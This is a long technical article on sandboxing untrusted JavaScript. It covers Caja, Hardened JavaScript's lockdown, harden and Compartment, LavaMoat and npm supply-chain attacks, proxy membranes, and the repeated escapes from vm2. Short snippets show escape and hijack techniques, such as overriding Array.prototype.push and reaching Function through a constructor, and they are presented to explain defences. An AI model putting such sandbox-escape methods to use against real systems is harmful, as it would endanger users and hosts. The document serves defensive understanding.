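Securitum describes three flaws that earned an outside researcher rewards from Google. JavaScript allows the same variable name to be spelled in several ways, and Caja's scan for dangerous names did not recognize all of the spellings. Guest code in Google Docs could therefore reach the real `window`. Google fixed this, but the newest version of JavaScript allowed another spelling. Caja's parser rejected that spelling, but the researcher found an error in how the parser handled comments and used it to hide the code. Google fixed that as well. Months later, he found a demonstration page on Google's developer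 site that still ran an old version of Caja, and used the first flaw again.

The November 2017 vulnerability arose because browsers had added new language features that could run text as code, and SES did not account for them. *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14* (Reid, 2017) calls the result "a complete breach of the Caja sandbox". Caja's maintainers went back to parsing and rewriting every script, so that code outside the subset they understood could not run. Running scripts without rewriting them had required knowing every feature of the browser, the difficulty that the 2008 specification had called "uncontrolled language growth".

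Caja's renaming of unapproved HTML elements caused another complete breach of the document sandbox. Browsers treat everything inside certain elements as plain text, even if it looks like markup. Once Caja had renamed such an element, the browser read its contents as markup, which Caja had never filtered (Reid 2019, *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*). Hosts that gave their guests no access to the document tree were unaffected.

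Some flaws were narrower. *Google Caja Discuss* on Google Groups lists a 2016 advisory about the wrappers for Google's APIs and a 2018 advisory about an optional feature of the old rewriting mode. The 2016 flaw was an error in taming, like the bad entries in E's list of approved Java methods.

### The end of the project

Google Apps Script moved away from Caja years before the project closed. In October 2015, Gupta (2015), a Google product manager, announced that iframes would replace its two older sandbox modes because iframes gave faster interfaces and more capabilities. Google's *Enum SandboxMode* confirms that both older modes had used Caja and that iframes became the default for all scripts on July 6, 2016. Gupta did not mention the security flaws, so the announcement gives no evidence that they influenced the decision.

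Some developers still wanted what Caja offered. In *Can Caja still be used in production?* (Bombach, 2016), a developer at the German newspaper site welt.de asked about using Caja to run students' widgets on the front page. He had found that several iframes made the site sluggish, and he needed widgets that could resize and interact with the page. Reid replied that iframes were much lighter than Caja where they could be used, but agreed that these were good reasons to look for an alternative to iframes.

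By then development had nearly stopped. Stay (2019), who also co-wrote the specification, observed in the question *Status of other sources of SES?* that very little had happened to Caja's code since 2014. Google set January 31, 2021 as the date it would archive the project and stop fixing even security problems. It explained that nobody had actively maintained Caja or kept it up to date with web security research, and that as a result both its own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities.

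Google did not explain in that notice why it had let maintenance lapse. The loss of Apps Script probably reduced the incentive to continue, and the 2017 breach shows how much work each browser change could create. Improved iframes had also replaced Caja for many simpler uses. These explanations are inferences that fit the dates.

Google recommended its Closure toolkit to people who had used Caja to sanitize HTML and CSS, and said that Search, Gmail, Docs and Maps already used the toolkit. Google named no replacement for running untrusted JavaScript inside a page. In the 2020 thread, Reid had recommended sandboxed iframes for widgets that did not need complex interaction with the page. Miller had pointed to a new version of SES that the company Agoric had rebuilt for modern JavaScript. That version led to Hardened JavaScript.

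## Lockdown, harden and Compartment in Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript lets programs from different authors share objects without a tool like Caja's cajoler first rewriting the code. Two features added to JavaScript in 2009 made this possible by providing protections that Caja had to supply itself. Strict mode, which a programmer switches on with a line at the top of a script, bans the `with` statement. It also leaves `this` undefined when a program calls a function without naming an object, so such calls no longer expose the global object. `Object.freeze` permanently prevents changes to an object's properties.

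In the talk *Hardened JavaScript*, published by Conffab, Kris Kowal argues that these additions were the last ones JavaScript needed to run strangers' code without heavy analysis or rewriting. Kowal is an engineer at Agoric, which builds a platform for smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements about digital assets). Agoric rebuilt Secure ECMAScript as a library called `ses`. The library's documentation, reproduced in Socket's *ses*, describes it as a shim, which is ordinary code that adds features a JavaScript engine lacks. The shim adds three operations: `lockdown`, `harden` and `Compartment`.

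### lockdown freezes what all code shares

Van Cutsem, in *A Practitioner's guide to Hardened JavaScript*, uses the example of a shared log that Alice should only write to and Bob should only read. The log stores each entry by calling `push`, a method on the shared `Array.prototype`. If Bob's code is hostile, it can attack the log without holding a reference to it:

```
const realPush = Array.prototype.push;
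Array.prototype.push = function (...items) {
    tellBob(items);
    return realPush.apply(this, items);
};
```

From then on, Bob receives a copy of everything that any program in the same realm pushes onto an array. A realm is a JavaScript environment with its own global object and intrinsics (built-in objects such as `Array` and `Object.prototype`).

Calling `lockdown()` removes unrecognized methods from the intrinsics and freezes what remains, so Bob's assignment fails. Some intrinsics, such as the prototype of asynchronous functions, have no global name. Any program can still reach that prototype by writing an asynchronous function and getting its prototype, so `lockdown` has to freeze it too.

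`lockdown` also tames some intrinsics. It removes an outdated method that changes an existing regular expression. It hides the stack traces that some engines attach to errors, because these can reveal the host's file layout. Generic versions replace text-comparison methods that would reveal the user's language settings.

Code that ran in the realm before `lockdown` may already have replaced `push`, so the host must trust all of that code. The host must also trust whatever tool packages the scripts, so the documentation recommends loading `ses` from a separate script tag.

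`lockdown` does not remove powerful objects from the initial global scope. If Bob's code runs there, it can still call `fetch`, the browser's function for making network requests.

### harden freezes everything reachable from an object

Alice's log is not an intrinsic, so `lockdown` leaves it unfrozen. Bob could replace `log.write` with a function that discards every message. `Object.freeze(log)` would prevent this, but like `caja.freeze`, it freezes only the log itself. JavaScript functions are objects too, so Bob could still attach his own `apply` method to `log.write`, and a program that later called `log.write.apply(...)` would run his code.

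`harden(log)` freezes the log, its methods, its prototype and everything else a program can reach by following properties and prototypes, including things the programmer may have wanted to keep changeable. Van Cutsem's first version of the log keeps its entries in an array stored in a property, so hardening it would freeze the array and the log could no longer record anything. His final version keeps the entries in a variable that the methods capture, as an E programmer would, and `harden` does not reach captured variables.

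The same rule limits what hardening can protect. Consider this counter:

```
let uses = 0;
const counter = harden({
    incr() {
        uses += 1;
        return uses;
    }
});
```

Once `counter` is hardened, nobody can replace `counter.incr` or add a property to `counter`. But each call to `counter.incr()` still changes `uses`, and two plugins that both hold the counter can signal to each other by calling it. If the method erased a disk, hardening would stop clients from replacing it but not from calling it. The programmer still has to decide which methods are safe to give away.

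`harden` also cannot freeze the contents of some built-in collections. Anyone who holds a hardened `Map`, JavaScript's table of keys and values, can still read and change its entries. A method can also expose an object's mutable contents. In Van Cutsem's original, unhardened log, `read` returns the internal array, so Bob can empty the log by setting the array's length to zero. In the final version, `read` returns a copy.

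### Compartment supplies the globals

Kowal describes a data service that lets customers filter its records by sending code, such as `item.price > 50 && item.size == 8`. If the service runs the code with an ordinary `eval`, a customer can drop every table by sending `database.dropAllTables()`, because the evaluated code can use any variable in scope where the service called `eval`. Freezing the intrinsics does not prevent this, since the attack changes none of them, and neither does hardening the database, since the method is working as its author intended.

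A compartment is an environment with its own global object that shares the realm's frozen intrinsics. The host decides which additional names exist in it. Here, the host gives a plugin a single function for printing text:

```
lockdown();
const print = harden((text) => { console.log(text); });
const room = new Compartment({
    globals: { print },
    __options__: true
});
room.evaluate(pluginSource);
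```

The `__options__` line only selects the newer way of passing arguments. If `pluginSource` contains hostile code, the attempts below turn out as follows.

| What the plugin tries | Result |
|---|---|
| `print("Hello")` | The text appears |
| `fetch(address)` | An error, because this compartment has no `fetch` |
| `Array.prototype.push = spy` | An error, because the prototype is frozen |
| `print.constructor("return globalThis")()` | An error, because the constructor is disabled |
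| `while (true) {}` | The loop runs forever and blocks the host |

The plugin can define its own globals because its global object starts out mutable. A host that runs two untrusted programs in the same compartment should freeze that object first, or the programs can use it to communicate.

The attack through `print.constructor` would work in ordinary JavaScript. Every function inherits a `constructor` property that leads to `Function`, which turns text into a new function that runs with the globals of the environment its `Function` came from. A plugin could therefore use the host's `print` to reach the host's `Function`, and then use that to get the host's global object, including `fetch`. To prevent this, `lockdown` replaces the inherited property with a dummy that only throws errors. Each compartment still has its own working `Function`, which creates functions limited to that compartment's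 globals.

New compartments also have no working clock and no `Math.random`, two sources of ambient authority that Caja gave to every module. If two programs share a random number generator, each call by the first affects what the second receives, so the documentation on Socket treats a shared generator as equivalent to a variable that both can read and write. A program with a clock can time other programs' work and infer what they are doing. A host that accepts these risks can supply `Math` or `Date` explicitly.

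Withholding both also suits Agoric's platform, where machines reach agreement by replaying the same messages through the same contracts. A contract that read the local clock could produce a different result on each machine.

### The names that leaked into compartments

The `ses` shim cannot modify the engine it runs in, so it has to build a compartment from existing language features. It evaluates the guest's code inside a `with` block, which the guest's own code cannot use because it runs in strict mode. The object in that block is a Proxy, an object with handler functions that intercept operations on it. When the guest uses a name it has not defined, the handlers determine the result.

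Until version 1.12.0, released in April 2025, the handler made the wrong decision for some names. Suppose a web page that uses `ses` also contains this script:

```
<script>
    const walletKey = loadKey();
</script>
```

A plugin in a compartment then mentions `walletKey`.

1. The plugin's compartment does not define the name, so the handler checks whether the page's `globalThis` has a property called `walletKey`.
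2. It has none, so the handler lets the search continue outside the `with` block. The maintainers wanted the engine to find nothing there and raise its usual, informative error.
3. The engine finds the page's constant and gives its value to the plugin.

The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *ses's global contour bindings leak into Compartment lexical scope* (2025), traces the flaw to the assumption that every top-level name is a property of `globalThis`. This was true in the 2009 version of JavaScript, but the language gained `let`, `const` and `class` in 2015. At the top level of a script, these create names that every script on the page can use but that are not properties of `globalThis`.

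The flaw, CVE-2025-32792, is a failure of loader isolation because the plugin got a key that the host had not passed to the compartment. An attacker would need to know the constant's name, but could easily find it by reading the scripts on a public page. Pages that avoided top-level `let`, `const` and `class` were safe, and some packaging tools convert these declarations to `var`, which does create a property on `globalThis`.

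Since version 1.12.0, the handler stops every name lookup at the `with` block, so an undefined name now yields `undefined` instead of raising an error. This differs slightly from normal JavaScript.

The advisory lists every earlier version as affected, so two reviews in 2021 missed the flaw. Neither a four-week assessment by three outside engineers nor a bug hunt led by MetaMask, the maker of a cryptocurrency wallet, found a serious vulnerability. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* also lists a 2023 hole that let a guest leak data, or possibly run arbitrary code, by combining the spread operator with dynamic `import`, which loads a module while a program runs. In both cases newer syntax gave the guest a way to escape, as it had in Caja's 2017 breach, so Hardened JavaScript still has to keep up with changes to the language even though it doesn't use a rewriter.

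### Endless loops, memory and timing

Guest code in a compartment shares the host's thread and memory, so it can loop forever or allocate memory until the whole program fails. `ses` limits neither running time nor memory use. A host that cannot accept this risk has to run the guest in a separate process that it can stop, and exchange messages with it.

Sharing a process also exposes the host to side channels in the processor. The time an operation takes can depend on data that another program has just used, so a guest that can measure very short intervals may be able to infer data it has no reference to. The design defends against this mainly by giving the guest no clock. The documentation claims that a guest in a fresh compartment cannot measure time at any resolution if `ses` and the platform under it are correct.

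The host can undo this defense by granting a guest other ways to measure time. Two programs that share a `SharedArrayBuffer`, a block of memory that several threads can change at once, can build a precise timer from it. If a guest needs a precise timer, the documentation recommends running it in an operating system process with no other guests and limiting what the host does there. The same reasoning suggests caution with network access, since an attacker's server can report the time, though much less precisely.

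The host also takes a risk when it reads a property of a guest's object, because this can run the guest's code. That code may throw an error or call back into the host while the host is halfway through an update. The host can avoid this by using promises to delay interacting with guest objects until its current work has finished.

### Assignments that fail after lockdown

According to the project's overview, *Endo*, most libraries written for Node.js work under Hardened JavaScript without changes. Shims are the clear exception, since they exist to change the intrinsics and have to run before `lockdown`.

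The most common failure in other code comes from a rule that JavaScript programmers call the override mistake. The following example reproduces it without `ses`:

```
"use strict";
const base = Object.freeze({ label: "none" });
const item = Object.create(base);
item.label = "ledger";   // raises an error
```

Assigning a new value to `item.label` fails even though `item` is not frozen. `item` inherits `label` from a frozen object, and in JavaScript, assignment cannot create a property on an object that inherits a read-only property of the same name. After `lockdown`, ordinary objects and arrays also inherit from frozen prototypes, so a library that assigns its own version of an inherited method can fail even though it never modifies the prototype.

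The fix is to define the property explicitly:

```
Object.defineProperty(item, "label", {
    value: "ledger", writable: true,
    enumerable: true, configurable: true
});
```

The maintainers report that library authors are generally willing to make this change. The change also helps people who turn on Node.js's own option for freezing intrinsics.

Giving each program its own realm would avoid frozen prototypes but would break other code. Each realm has its own `Array`, so an array from one realm fails an `instanceof Array` test in another. In *NodeShield*, Cornelissen and Balliu (2025) tested a tool that restricts Node.js packages and gives files separate sets of intrinsics. Of 86 packages and applications, three were incompatible, two of them because of `instanceof Array`. This is rough evidence that the problem is uncommon, at least in server code.

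### LavaMoat, MetaMask and XS

A JavaScript application usually contains far more third-party code than code written by its own developers. Cornelissen and Balliu cite research showing that using a single package from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, means trusting 79 others on average, from 40 maintainers. Node.js normally gives all of them the application's full access to files and the network.

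MetaMask created LavaMoat to divide that access. It runs each package in its own compartment under a policy file that lists the globals the package may use and the other packages it may load. LavaMoat can generate this file based on the powers each package appears to need, and developers then review it. For example, the policy might give a data-encoding package one text-conversion function and give `fetch` to another package. These limits apply to whole packages, so a flaw in one function exposes everything its package was granted.

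MetaMask uses LavaMoat on its own code and build tools, and to sandbox Snaps, the plugins for its wallet. Agoric runs smart contracts in Hardened JavaScript. XS, Moddable's JavaScript engine for small devices, implements `lockdown`, `harden` and `Compartment` directly, so it does not need the shim's `with` block and Proxy. Manufacturers can use compartments to let customers script their own devices.

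### LavaMoat and the npm attacks of 2025 and 2026

On September 8, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 npm packages that together had more than 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025). One was `chalk`, which colors text in a terminal. In a browser, the malicious code replaced `fetch` with a version that swapped cryptocurrency addresses in responses for similar-looking ones belonging to the attackers. It also changed the recipient in requests to the user's wallet.

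In *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, Obici tested this version of `chalk` under LavaMoat. The policy was generated from the previous, harmless version and allowed the package to read two properties that identify the browser. The malicious version failed with an error when it tried to redefine `fetch`. Even if it had got past that step, the policy would have denied it access to the wallet.

This is one demonstration with one package, and it depended on generating the policy before the attack. If a developer regenerates the policy while the malicious version is installed, LavaMoat detects that the package uses `fetch` and the wallet, and may grant it access to both. Obici's firm, OtterSec, had audited LavaMoat's plugin for the packaging tool Webpack in late 2024 and found ways to bypass its protection.

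LavaMoat protects an application only if the application's own developers use it. The same attack compromised `debug`, a package that MetaMask's software development kit depends on. GitLab's *MetaMask SDK indirectly exposed via malicious debug@4.4.2 dependency* (2025) warned developers who had installed the kit or updated its dependencies during a two-and-a-half-hour window and then deployed their applications. MetaMask's use of LavaMoat on its own wallet could not protect those applications.

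The best broader evidence comes from tests of NodeShield, which also enforces a policy for each package but groups powers into seven categories, such as files, network and running commands. Cornelissen and Balliu ran 67 samples of known malware and concluded that NodeShield could have stopped 66. For many samples, this result depends on a developer reviewing a new package's powers and refusing suspicious ones. Policies generated from earlier, harmless versions stopped three of the four malicious updates that attacked a running program. The fourth, `node-ipc`, was not stopped because its harmless version already had access to files and the network.

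They did not test LavaMoat, which they say gives stronger guarantees but imposes more restrictions. LavaMoat's policies can be narrower than NodeShield's categories, but under either tool, a package that legitimately needs both files and the network could misuse that access.

Many npm attacks never reach a compartment, because npm lets a package run scripts when a developer installs it. In the collection from which Cornelissen and Balliu drew their samples, 1,594 packages attacked during installation and only 41 attacked a running program. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes the Shai-Hulud campaigns of that year, which attacked during installation, stole credentials and used them to publish more infected packages.

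By August 2026, the ChainDrop worm had infected more than 400 npm packages with two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). Microsoft's *ChainDrop supply chain compromise* explains that the worm uses a stolen publishing token to add a script to each package the token's owner can publish, and npm runs that script before installation. The worm may therefore already have the developer's credentials by the time the application calls `lockdown`.

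The remedy is to stop such scripts from running. npm has a setting that disables them all, but some packages need theirs. *Mitigating Postinstall Attacks like the Shai-Hulud Worm* (Kowal, 2025) therefore points to a separate LavaMoat tool, allow-scripts, which lets developers choose which packages may run scripts. allow-scripts does not confine a script once a developer has allowed it.

### The standards proposals

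`lockdown`, `harden` and `Compartment` are not part of the JavaScript standard, unlike `Object.freeze` and strict mode. TC39, the committee that maintains the standard, moves proposals through numbered stages, and a feature at Stage 4 is ready for inclusion. *Compartments*, by Miller, Patiño and colleagues, proposes adding compartments to the standard. The proposal went to the committee for Stage 1 in spring 2020 and was still at that stage in late 2025, which means only that the committee considers the problem worth studying.

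ShadowRealm, a related proposal that had reached Stage 3 by 2022, would let a program create a fresh realm and run code in it. Igalia's *Summary of the February 2025 TC39 plenary* (2025) reported that the committee's open questions appeared to be resolved and that the proposal's supporters still had to gauge interest. Each ShadowRealm would have its own intrinsics, so programs in different ones could not share ordinary objects the way programs in compartments can.

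Supporters of compartments are also pursuing smaller proposals. In *new Global*, Tenerowicz, Kowal and colleagues propose a constructor that creates a global object with its own `eval` and `Function`. As of August 2025, they had not presented it for Stage 1.

Work on modules is further along. TC39's *ECMAScript Module Phase Imports* (draft, April 2026) is at Stage 2.7, which means the committee has approved the design in principle and wants tests. The proposal would let a program obtain a module before linking and running it. Casonato and Bedford, who lead the proposal, describe this as groundwork for later features, including loaders that control what a module's imports refer to. The proposal does not confine code by itself, so developers who want compartments outside XS still have to use the shim.

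## Membranes built from JavaScript proxies and how they were escaped

In E, a wrapper can forward any message with a single `match` clause. A JavaScript wrapper must handle more operations, because programs also read, assign, list and delete properties, and freeze objects. A Proxy's handler functions can intercept all of these operations, so a programmer can use proxies to build a membrane around ordinary objects.

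```
const carol = { title: "Ledger" };
const proxy = new Proxy(carol, {
    get(target, name) {
        console.log("reading", name);
        return target[name];
    }
});
proxy.title;   // prints "reading title", gives "Ledger"
```

`new Proxy` takes a target and a handler. The handler can define up to thirteen functions, called traps, one for each kind of operation. `get` runs when a program reads a property, `set` when it assigns one, and `apply` when it calls the proxy as a function. If the handler lacks a trap for an operation, the JavaScript engine performs that operation on the target.

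### A frozen object that changes

Van Cutsem and Miller, who designed JavaScript's proxies, had to reconcile them with `Object.freeze`. Suppose a plugin passes Alice an order. She confirms that the order is frozen, reads `order.price` to check the payment, and reads it again to print the invoice. Freezing guarantees that both reads return the same number, but a proxy that appeared frozen could return 100 the first time and 1 the second.

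In their first design, freezing a proxy turned it into an ordinary object that its handler no longer controlled. This kept the guarantee, but a membrane could then no longer revoke access to anything a program had frozen. The design that entered the language in 2015 leaves the handler in place and checks its answers against the target. When a program reads `proxy.price`, the engine goes through these steps:

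1. It calls the handler's `get` trap with the target and the name "price".
2. The trap returns a value.
3. The engine looks up `price` on the target. If the target has a `price` that nobody can ever change, the engine compares the two values.
4. If they differ, the engine throws an error. Otherwise the program receives the trap's value.

Other traps have similar checks. For example, a proxy can report that it accepts no new properties only if its target accepts none. A proxy can therefore appear frozen only if its target is frozen, and then it cannot misreport the target's fixed values. The check on `get` covers only properties the target has, so a handler can still return any value for a property missing from a frozen target.

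### Shadow targets

This check causes a problem for membranes. Suppose Carol has a frozen object, `settings`, whose `logger` property refers to her log. The membrane has to give Bob a wrapper for the log. If `settings` is the proxy's target, the engine compares the wrapper with the real log and throws an error because they differ. Returning the real log would pass the check but give Bob an unwrapped reference.

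The solution is to make the proxy's target a dummy object, called a shadow target, and keep the real object in a variable that only the handler can access.

```
function makeProxy(real) {
    const shadow = {};
    return new Proxy(shadow, {
        get(_, name) { return toGuest(real[name]); },
        isExtensible() {
            if (!Object.isExtensible(real)) { copyAndLock(real, shadow); }
            return Object.isExtensible(shadow);
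        }
        // eleven more traps
    });
}
```

The function `toGuest` wraps a value on its way to Bob. When Bob calls `Object.isFrozen` on the proxy, the engine first runs the `isExtensible` trap. Because Carol's object is closed to new properties, the trap calls `copyAndLock`, which copies each property to the shadow with a wrapper in place of the log. It then applies the same restrictions and closes the shadow too. When Bob later reads `logger`, the engine compares the wrapper he is about to receive with the one stored in the shadow, and they match.

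The shadow has to be the same kind of object as the real one, because `typeof` and `Array.isArray` classify a proxy by its target. The trap's answers also have to match the shadow. According to the *Changelog* of vm2, a sandbox for Node.js, a 2026 security fix made looping methods fail on frozen host arrays because the trap's answer about whether the array could gain properties did not match the target.

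### One object, one wrapper

The comparison with the shadow succeeds only if `toGuest` returns the same wrapper for the log every time. Miller's E code would fail this comparison because it makes a new wrapper each time an object crosses the membrane.

Programs also compare objects themselves. If Bob reads `report.owner` twice, he expects `===` to find the two results identical. If he passes Carol's wrapper to a method that checks whether its argument is Carol, the method needs to receive Carol herself. The membrane must therefore reuse wrappers and remove a wrapper when the object returns to its own side. It can do both with two tables:

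```
const guestView = new WeakMap();  // host-side object -> guest-side object
const hostView = new WeakMap();   // guest-side object -> host-side object

function toGuest(value) {
    if (Object(value) !== value) { return value; }   // plain data
    if (!guestView.has(value)) {
        const proxy = makeProxy(value);
        guestView.set(value, proxy);
        hostView.set(proxy, value);
    }
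    return guestView.get(value);
}
```

The first time Carol crosses the membrane, `guestView` has no entry for her, so the function creates a proxy and records the pair in both tables. The next time, the function finds that proxy in `guestView`. When Bob sends the proxy back, a matching function called `toHost` looks it up in `hostView` and finds Carol.

A `WeakMap` is a table whose entries do not keep their keys alive. Once nothing else in the program refers to Carol or her proxy, the engine can delete both. An ordinary `Map` would keep in memory every object that had ever crossed the membrane, for as long as the membrane existed.

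### Salesforce's distortions

Salesforce, which sells business software that customers extend with their own and third-party components, uses a proxy membrane called near-membrane. Its *Isolated Realm Code Execution Design Document* describes a host realm, called blue, and a guest realm, called red. In a browser, the library gets the red realm from a hidden iframe on the same site, then removes the iframe from the page. The guest's JavaScript intrinsics still work, but the guest loses the iframe's own access to the network and storage.

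Each realm runs its own copy of the membrane's code. The two copies exchange functions called pointers instead of objects. Calling a pointer puts its object in a variable that only the membrane's code reads, much as opening a sealed box in E puts its contents in a hidden variable. This design also suits ShadowRealm, a proposed way to create a realm without an iframe, because ShadowRealm lets only functions and primitive values cross its boundary. The proposal had gone back to Stage 2.7 of the standards process by February 2025.

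The host sets its policy through a distortion, a function that the membrane calls on each host value before wrapping it for the guest:

```
function distort(value) {
    if (value === window.fetch) { return limitedFetch; }
    return value;
}
```

A distortion can block a function, substitute a weaker one, or add logging. If it returns an object or function unchanged, the guest can use its full power through the proxy. The design document therefore describes the guarantee as "integrity, not security". The membrane by itself keeps the guest from corrupting the host's objects, but any limits on what the guest may do with them must come from the distortions.

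Distortions also apply only at the boundary. If the host gives the guest a function `loadReport` that calls `fetch`, that call uses the host's original `fetch`, because JavaScript functions run in the realm that defined them. The guest has no permission to use the original `fetch` but has some authority over the network through `loadReport`, and a reviewer has to read that function to find out how much.

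### Figma's separate interpreter

Figma, which makes a browser-based design tool, launched plugins in 2019 using a library called the Realms shim. Like near-membrane, the shim took a fresh realm from an iframe on the same site and relied on careful wrapping to keep guest code from reaching host objects. Later that year, after researchers reported ways to escape the shim, Figma replaced it with QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter written in C.

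Figma compiled the interpreter to WebAssembly, a low-level code format for browsers. A WebAssembly program can use only the memory and functions that its host gives it. A plugin's objects are bytes in the interpreter's memory rather than JavaScript objects in the browser's engine, so no prototype or constructor connects them to the page. Figma's own code has to pass every value between the plugin and the page, and a mistake in a function it exposes can still give a plugin too much access.

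### vm2 closes and reopens

vm2 shows what can happen when the wrapping has gaps. Patrik Simek started it in about 2014 to run untrusted code inside a Node.js process without giving up speed. Node.js has a built-in module, `vm`, that creates a new realm in the same process but does not confine the code in it. vm2 adds proxies wherever objects pass between the realms. As cmdresearch, in *JS Sandbox Fundamentals*, explains, it keeps its wrappers in a weak map and replaces `Function` and similar constructors with an empty frozen object.

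That replacement is essential because an unwrapped host object usually leads through its constructor to the host's `Function`, as in the `print.constructor` attack on compartments. From there the guest can reach `process`, a global that lets it run commands on the machine, so an attacker needs only one unwrapped host object of almost any kind.

vm2's older documentation called it "immune to all known methods of attacks". Vonblankenburg (2023), in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*, counts no security advisories on GitHub in its first eight years and then eight within a year, seven of them in four months. More than 200,000 projects on GitHub used the library, and essentially two people maintained it. In July 2023, Simek announced its end in a letter to users. He wrote that he faced an escape so complicated that repairing it seemed impossible, and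 recommended a different library, isolated-vm.

The other maintainer, XmiliaH, blamed Node.js for intercepting calls from the sandbox and passing arguments that no proxy had wrapped. If so, more volunteers would not have solved the problem, because Node.js had references to objects on both sides of the membrane and could connect them without going through it.

Simek nevertheless resumed work in late October 2025 with version 3.10, titled "Resurrection". heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* found no explanation for the change of mind. The new vm2 documentation is much more cautious, predicting further escapes and recommending stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. Even so, Socket's *vm2* listed about 1.2 million downloads a week in mid-2026.

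### Promises, WebAssembly and writable prototypes

The first serious flaw after the return involved promises, objects that stand for a result that will arrive later. A program registers callbacks on a promise, and if the operation fails, a callback receives an error object. vm2 gives its guests a modified `Promise` that cleans these values before callbacks receive them. But JavaScript's `async` functions always return the realm's original kind of promise. OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026) explains that vm2 cleaned the callbacks on its own promises but not on the originals. A host error could therefore reach a guest's callback unwrapped.

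A guest can also receive an error by catching it. vm2 rewrites the guest's source so that each `catch` block cleans the error before the guest sees it. Node.js 25 let WebAssembly code catch JavaScript errors too, but vm2 does not rewrite WebAssembly, so the guest could provoke an error that belonged to the host realm and catch it there. OSV's *GHSA-ffh4-j6h5-pg66* (2026) reports a full escape that needed no cooperation from the host. vm2 has since removed the feature that WebAssembly needs to catch these errors, according to its later documentation.

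In CVE-2026-44005, vm2 gave guests proxies for the host's `Object.prototype`, `Array.prototype` and `Function.prototype`. The proxies forwarded assignments, so even without an unwrapped object, a guest could change the methods that all the host's code inherited. OSV's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026) rates the flaw 10, the maximum severity. The repair blocks writes to a list of protected host objects.

The table includes two flaws from later in the year. Severity scores run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is critical.

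| Flaw | Published in 2026 | Severity | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22709, promise callbacks | January | 9.8 | Before 3.10.2 | 3.10.2 |
| CVE-2026-26956, WebAssembly | May | 9.8 | 3.10.4 on Node.js 25 | 3.10.5 |
| CVE-2026-44005, host prototypes | May | 10.0 | 3.9.6 to 3.10.5 | 3.11.0 |
| GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj, indirect calls | August | 9.8 | Up to 3.11.5 | 3.11.6 |
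| CVE-2026-100721, module list | September | 9.0 | Before 3.12.2 | 3.12.2 |

### Repairs that led to new escapes

These five are a sample. The Hacker News (2026) listed a dozen critical flaws in May, and version 3.11.4 alone closed ten advisories, several of which concerned earlier fixes.

In one case, the maintainers wanted to stop guests from influencing which constructor a host array uses for its results. Their fix temporarily cleared the relevant settings and saved the old ones in an ordinary array in the guest's realm. That array inherited from an `Array.prototype` that the guest could modify, so a guest could add code there that received the next saved record and used it to reach the host's `Function`. This is the same attack as the one on Alice's log in the previous section, but against the membrane's internal data. The maintainers then adopted a rule that the membrane's internal containers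 must never run guest code.

The August flaw came from a blocklist. An earlier repair had used it to stop guests from changing a host object's prototype through an indirect call, in which one function calls another on the guest's behalf. OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) describes how an attacker could bypass the repair by adding another layer of indirection.

Symbols caused trouble because they look like plain data. A symbol is a value that can serve as a property name, and `Symbol.for` returns the same symbol in every realm. Node.js gives some of these symbols a meaning, so that when it prints an object, for example, it calls the method stored under one of them. A guest that obtained the symbol could make Node.js call the guest's code directly, bypassing the membrane. vm2 first blocked three such symbols and later every symbol whose name begins with `nodejs.`.

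New engine features created more ways to escape. Node.js 26 enabled a feature that let WebAssembly create promises that inherited from the host's `Promise.prototype` with no proxy in between, so vm2 removed the feature from its sandbox.

The September flaw was in how vm2 checked module permissions, not in its proxies. A host can let its guests load certain modules, but vm2 compared only the beginning of a module's path with the permitted ones. According to the vulnerability feed OffSeq (2026), permission to load one module could therefore extend to a neighboring module whose name began the same way. In the affected configuration, the neighboring module's code ran in the host. Any sandbox that grants access by matching names could have the same flaw.

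### Would a locked-down host have helped?

A single missed path defeats any membrane in one sense, because it gives the guest a reference that the switch cannot revoke. How much the guest gains depends on the object. The errors that escaped from vm2 were mostly useless in themselves, and attackers wanted them only because they led to the host's `Function`.

If the host had run `lockdown`, that route would have ended at a dummy constructor that throws an error. The guest would have been left with an error object, its message, and anything else the error referred to. The protection comes from disabling the inherited constructor, a form of taming. Freezing the host's intrinsics alone would not have been enough, because a frozen `Function` still runs text as code. Neither measure would have limited the damage if the leaked object had been an open file or database connection.

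Freezing directly blocks CVE-2026-44005, because no code can write to a frozen prototype. It would also have prevented the theft of the saved record if both the guest's and the host's intrinsics had been frozen. It would not have fixed the September flaw.

vm2's failures therefore had two causes. The engine and Node.js kept creating errors and promises that the membrane did not wrap, and the untamed host turned a leak of almost any object into a complete takeover. This reasoning relies on how `lockdown` is supposed to work, and a trial of the published exploits against a locked-down host would be better evidence.

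vm2 could hardly have required `lockdown`, since it was meant to fit into existing Node.js applications, some of whose libraries modify the intrinsics. Compartments avoid much of the problem by sharing one set of intrinsics between host and guest. An error that the engine creates then has the same harmless prototype whichever side receives it. But compartments have had escapes of their own.

### Separate engines, processes and virtual machines

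isolated-vm, the library Simek recommended in 2023, gives each guest its own instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Node.js. Endor Labs describes the result as a separate heap and separate built-ins, with no objects shared with the host. A guest cannot climb from an error to the host's `Function`, because no reference leads there. To escape, it generally has to find a flaw in the engine or in the code that carries values across.

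Endor Labs wrote its comparison while reporting such a flaw in isolated-vm itself, a critical type confusion, in which a program treats a piece of memory as the wrong kind of value. Stronger boundaries also failed in 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes flaws in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly outside the browser. In October, the cloud company Vercel confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The researcher who found it reported going from inside a virtual machine to full control of the host, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026).

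The security of a proxy membrane in an ordinary host depends on correctly handling every language feature that can produce an object, including features that do not exist yet. With a separate engine, security depends on the engine's memory safety and on a fixed set of functions for passing values, which a reviewer can list. Counts of reported flaws do not reliably show which is safer, because researchers do not examine each system equally closely.

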